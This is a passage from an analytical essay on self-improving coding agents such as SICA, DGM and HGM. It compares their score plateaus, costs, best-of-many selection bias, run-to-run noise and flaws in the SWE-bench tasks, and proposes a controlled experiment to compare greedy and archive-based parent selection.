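| SICA, 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% | 15 rounds | 3,400, including 800 on SWE-bench | $7,000 | round 9 |
| DGM, up to 200 from SWE-bench Verified | 20% | 50% | 80 rounds | 3,000 to 3,800 | $22,000 | – (best version came after round 56) |
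| HGM, SWE-Verified-60 | 40.0% | 56.7% | about 55 versions | 800 | – | – |
| HGM, all of SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 61.4% | about 220 versions | 8,000 | – | – |
| DGM, 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | about 25 edits | 810 | $45 | – |
| HGM, 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 88.3% | about 59 edits | 800 | $30 | – |
| ELITE, 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% | 10 rounds | 0 | $8 | round 2, in the traced run |

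SICA leveled off after far fewer rounds and much less spending than DGM. Its first ten versions, up to round 9, cost about $4,400, whereas DGM had spent about $15,000 by round 56 and had not yet made its best version. SICA's final score was still no lower, so an early plateau isn't necessarily a low one. Because the two runs differed in many other ways, this doesn't show that following one lineage works better.

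On the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the ranking by cost is nearly the reverse of the ranking by score. If ELITE's costs were the same in every round, its large first update cost about $1.60. Each DGM edit cost about $1.80, including testing, so the same money would have covered about one edit.

The 80% mark also depends on when the researchers stop the run, so a short run nearly always seems to level off early. If Robeyns and colleagues had stopped SICA after round 8, its best score would have been 38%, and it would have made 80% of its gain by round 4.

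### Why the best of many scores is too high

The best of many scores is usually a lucky one. If all versions are equally good and chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of σ, the best score will exceed their true rate by about 0.56σ for two versions, 1.27σ for six and 2.16σ for forty. With a true rate of 40% and a σ of 4 points, the best of forty versions would score nearly 49%, even though no edit had improved anything.

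The size of σ therefore matters. The standard error formula gives 7.1 points for 50 tasks, which is too high here because every version attempts the same tasks and only the variation between repeated runs counts.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured that variation by running each of its agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and found a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst runs. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the same words each time, did not remove the variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to the infrastructure and puts the standard deviation at more than 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 from the formula. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 4.7 points on 50 tasks and 4.3 on 60.

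DGM tests in stages, which removes some of the bias because the last 140 tasks weren't used to decide whether to promote a version. If luck raises a version's score on the first 60 tasks by five percentage points, it raises the score on all 200 by only 1.5.

### SICA before and after round 9

SICA's rise from 47% in round 9 to 53% in round 14 is compatible with no progress at all after round 9. Scores in rounds 9 to 15 average 45%, or 47.5% without the drop to 27% in round 13. Without that drop, the remaining six scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The best of six equally good versions with that average and spread should score about 52%.

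This calculation is slightly circular, because the 53% itself contributes to the spread. Using the 4.7-point spread from the repeated runs instead gives an expected best score of 53.5%, so the conclusion holds. But the round 13 score is about 20 points below the others, more than four times that spread, so either the edit did real damage or something went wrong in the test.

The scores could also reflect real progress. The two highest of the six came last, in rounds 14 and 15, which would happen one time in fifteen if the order were random. A straight line through the six scores rises by 1.1 points per round, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the true trend could be flat or as steep as nearly 3 points per round.

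Rounds 4 to 8 show why a flat stretch is weak evidence of a ceiling. They average 33%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the expected best score among five equally good versions is 38%, which matches SICA's best in those rounds. After round 8, the average rose by about 12 points, several times more than noise would explain. A single run isn't enough to tell whether progress has stopped for good or only for a few rounds, and Robeyns and colleagues describe their run as relatively short and don't claim that it reached saturation.

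Running versions 9 and 14 ten more times each on the 50 tasks would cost about $2,000 at SICA's average price. The difference between their average scores would have a standard error of about 2 points, small enough to tell whether the six-point gain was real. The reruns would not show how SICA would have performed in round 20.

### The frozen model and the starting harness

Even a real plateau may come from the frozen model rather than the rule for choosing parents, as in SICA's run on mathematics and science questions. The model affects the curve both by solving the tasks and, usually, by proposing the edits. Robeyns and colleagues struggled to get SICA to propose ideas that were both new and feasible. Zhang and colleagues expect further progress with DGM to require better reasoning as well as more efficient use of computing power. Their harness scored 50%, but the same code scored 59.5%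 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the harness could support a higher score.

Repeated attempts give a rough idea of how much more a model could do. If it solves a task once in five tries, it has the necessary ability, and a better harness might help it succeed more often. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested three models on Terminal-Bench with a fixed harness. On average, the models solved 67.6% of the tasks in a single attempt and 82.0% at least once in five attempts. Evolving the harness with access to the test results raised the single-attempt score only to 69.7%, so the models evidently had ability that the evolved harnesses did not use.

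The gain disappeared on new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version using ten others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. They suggest that Terminal-Bench scores depend little on the harness, because a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve.

The same researchers found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The agent could edit its memory, skills and tools during a game, so this tests runtime self-editing. Scores run up to 100 and are higher when the agent needs fewer actions relative to a human. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 with self-editing, and GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Editing memory alone produced less than half of each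 gain. The agents also wrote tools for exploring the games, such as one for comparing frames.

Live-SWE-agent's small gains with recent models therefore do not reflect a general limit on runtime self-editing. Bash already provides most of what a bug-fixing agent needs, but it has no command for working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The room for improvement on such games may also disappear, since the developers of the experiment's harness report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.

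A strong starting harness can also flatten a curve by leaving fewer easy faults to fix. On SWE-Verified-60, HGM fixed a net 10 of its starting agent's 36 failures, or 28%. On the full benchmark, it started from a stronger agent and fixed a net 41 of 234 failures, or 18%, with slightly more evaluations per task. Wang and colleagues say that simple strategies tend to plateau from such a start, but they ran only HGM from it.

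A run that improves slowly at first has not necessarily hit a ceiling. ELITE's run from mini-SWE-agent made most of its gain after the first update. Ren and colleagues also measured gains on tasks outside the search, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified (only four tasks) and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot (only three).

### When the benchmark sets the limit

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether limits in the models or faults in the tasks explained the small gain. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

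In 49 of these tasks, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behavior that the description doesn't specify.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It published examples of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproducing details of the original fixes. The three tasks in these examples are among the 140 that DGM uses in its last stage of testing. OpenAI did not test the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DGM used, so this is not evidence that DGM's score came from memorization. But if a model has memorized a fix, its result on that task depends less on its harness, which makes the task a poor test of self-editing.

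If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the roughly 81% where progress had slowed. Claude Opus 5 has since failed only 15 tasks, so that slowdown was not a ceiling. Unless someone had repaired the tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Remembering the original fix would help a model pass a test that expects a particular function name, although a strong model may sometimes guess the name from the surrounding code.

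A change in the test setup can also move an apparent limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that upgrading the institute's harness, environments and token limits raised models' scores significantly. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed. It had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks contain errors, but the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty are 16% of the benchmark.

These faults probably don't explain why SICA and DGM finished at about 50%, far below any limit the tests impose. They matter more for newer runs. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the website NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. HGM's best run solved 54 of the 60 tasks in its subset. Either the subset has fewer faulty tasks than the full benchmark, or agents can pass many of the faulty ones anyway. In both cases, a better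 system could solve at most six more tasks.

The quality of the fixes can also change while the score stays flat. In METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and judged many of them not good enough to merge. One of the three projects was Sphinx, which supplies 25 of the tasks in SWE-Verified-60. An edit that leads an agent to write cleaner fixes could be valuable to those maintainers without changing the agent's resolve rate.

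### An experiment that could decide the question

A direct test would run the same system with two rules for choosing parents, one greedy and one that samples from an archive. Everything else would be identical, including the starting agent, the models, the number of edits per round and the budget of task evaluations. Researchers would save the chosen agent from each run after 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 evaluations, then test all the saved agents on tasks that neither run had used. These test results would play no part in choosing the agents, which removes the best-of-many bias.

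The number of runs depends on how much the results vary. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Both numbers fit the usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

n = 16σ²/d²

where n is the number of runs for each system, σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. In a test of self-editing, one run means a complete search from the starting agent, not a retest of the final agent.

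| Standard deviation between searches | Searches per rule to detect 5 points | Searches per rule to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points, as in DGM's three Polyglot runs | 4 | 1 |
| 4 points, an assumed middle value | 11 | 3 |
| 8.5 points, as in He's simulations of DGM | 47 | 12 |

The formula is too optimistic for very small numbers of searches, and one search isn't enough to estimate how much results vary. Twelve searches per rule would be reasonable.

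This is affordable with a cheap model. DGM's search on SWE-bench Pro cost $45 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 810 evaluations, so a search with 1,600 would cost about $90, and 24 of them about $2,200. Testing four saved agents from each search on 200 new tasks would add about $1,100, bringing the total to about $3,300, less than half the price of SICA's single run. The tasks would need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, and recent enough that their fixes were not in the model's training data.

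One useful control would test the unedited agent as many times as the other systems test new versions and report its best score, to show how much a curve can rise by luck alone. Another would use the same budget for repeated attempts with the original harness, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend. Repeating the searches from a stronger harness would show whether the result depends on having many easy faults to fix.

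Greedy selection would have a harmful early ceiling if its score on the new tasks stopped rising between 800 and 1,600 evaluations while the archive's score kept rising and overtook it. If both leveled off at the same score and the greedy system got there first, it would be the better choice despite its earlier ceiling.
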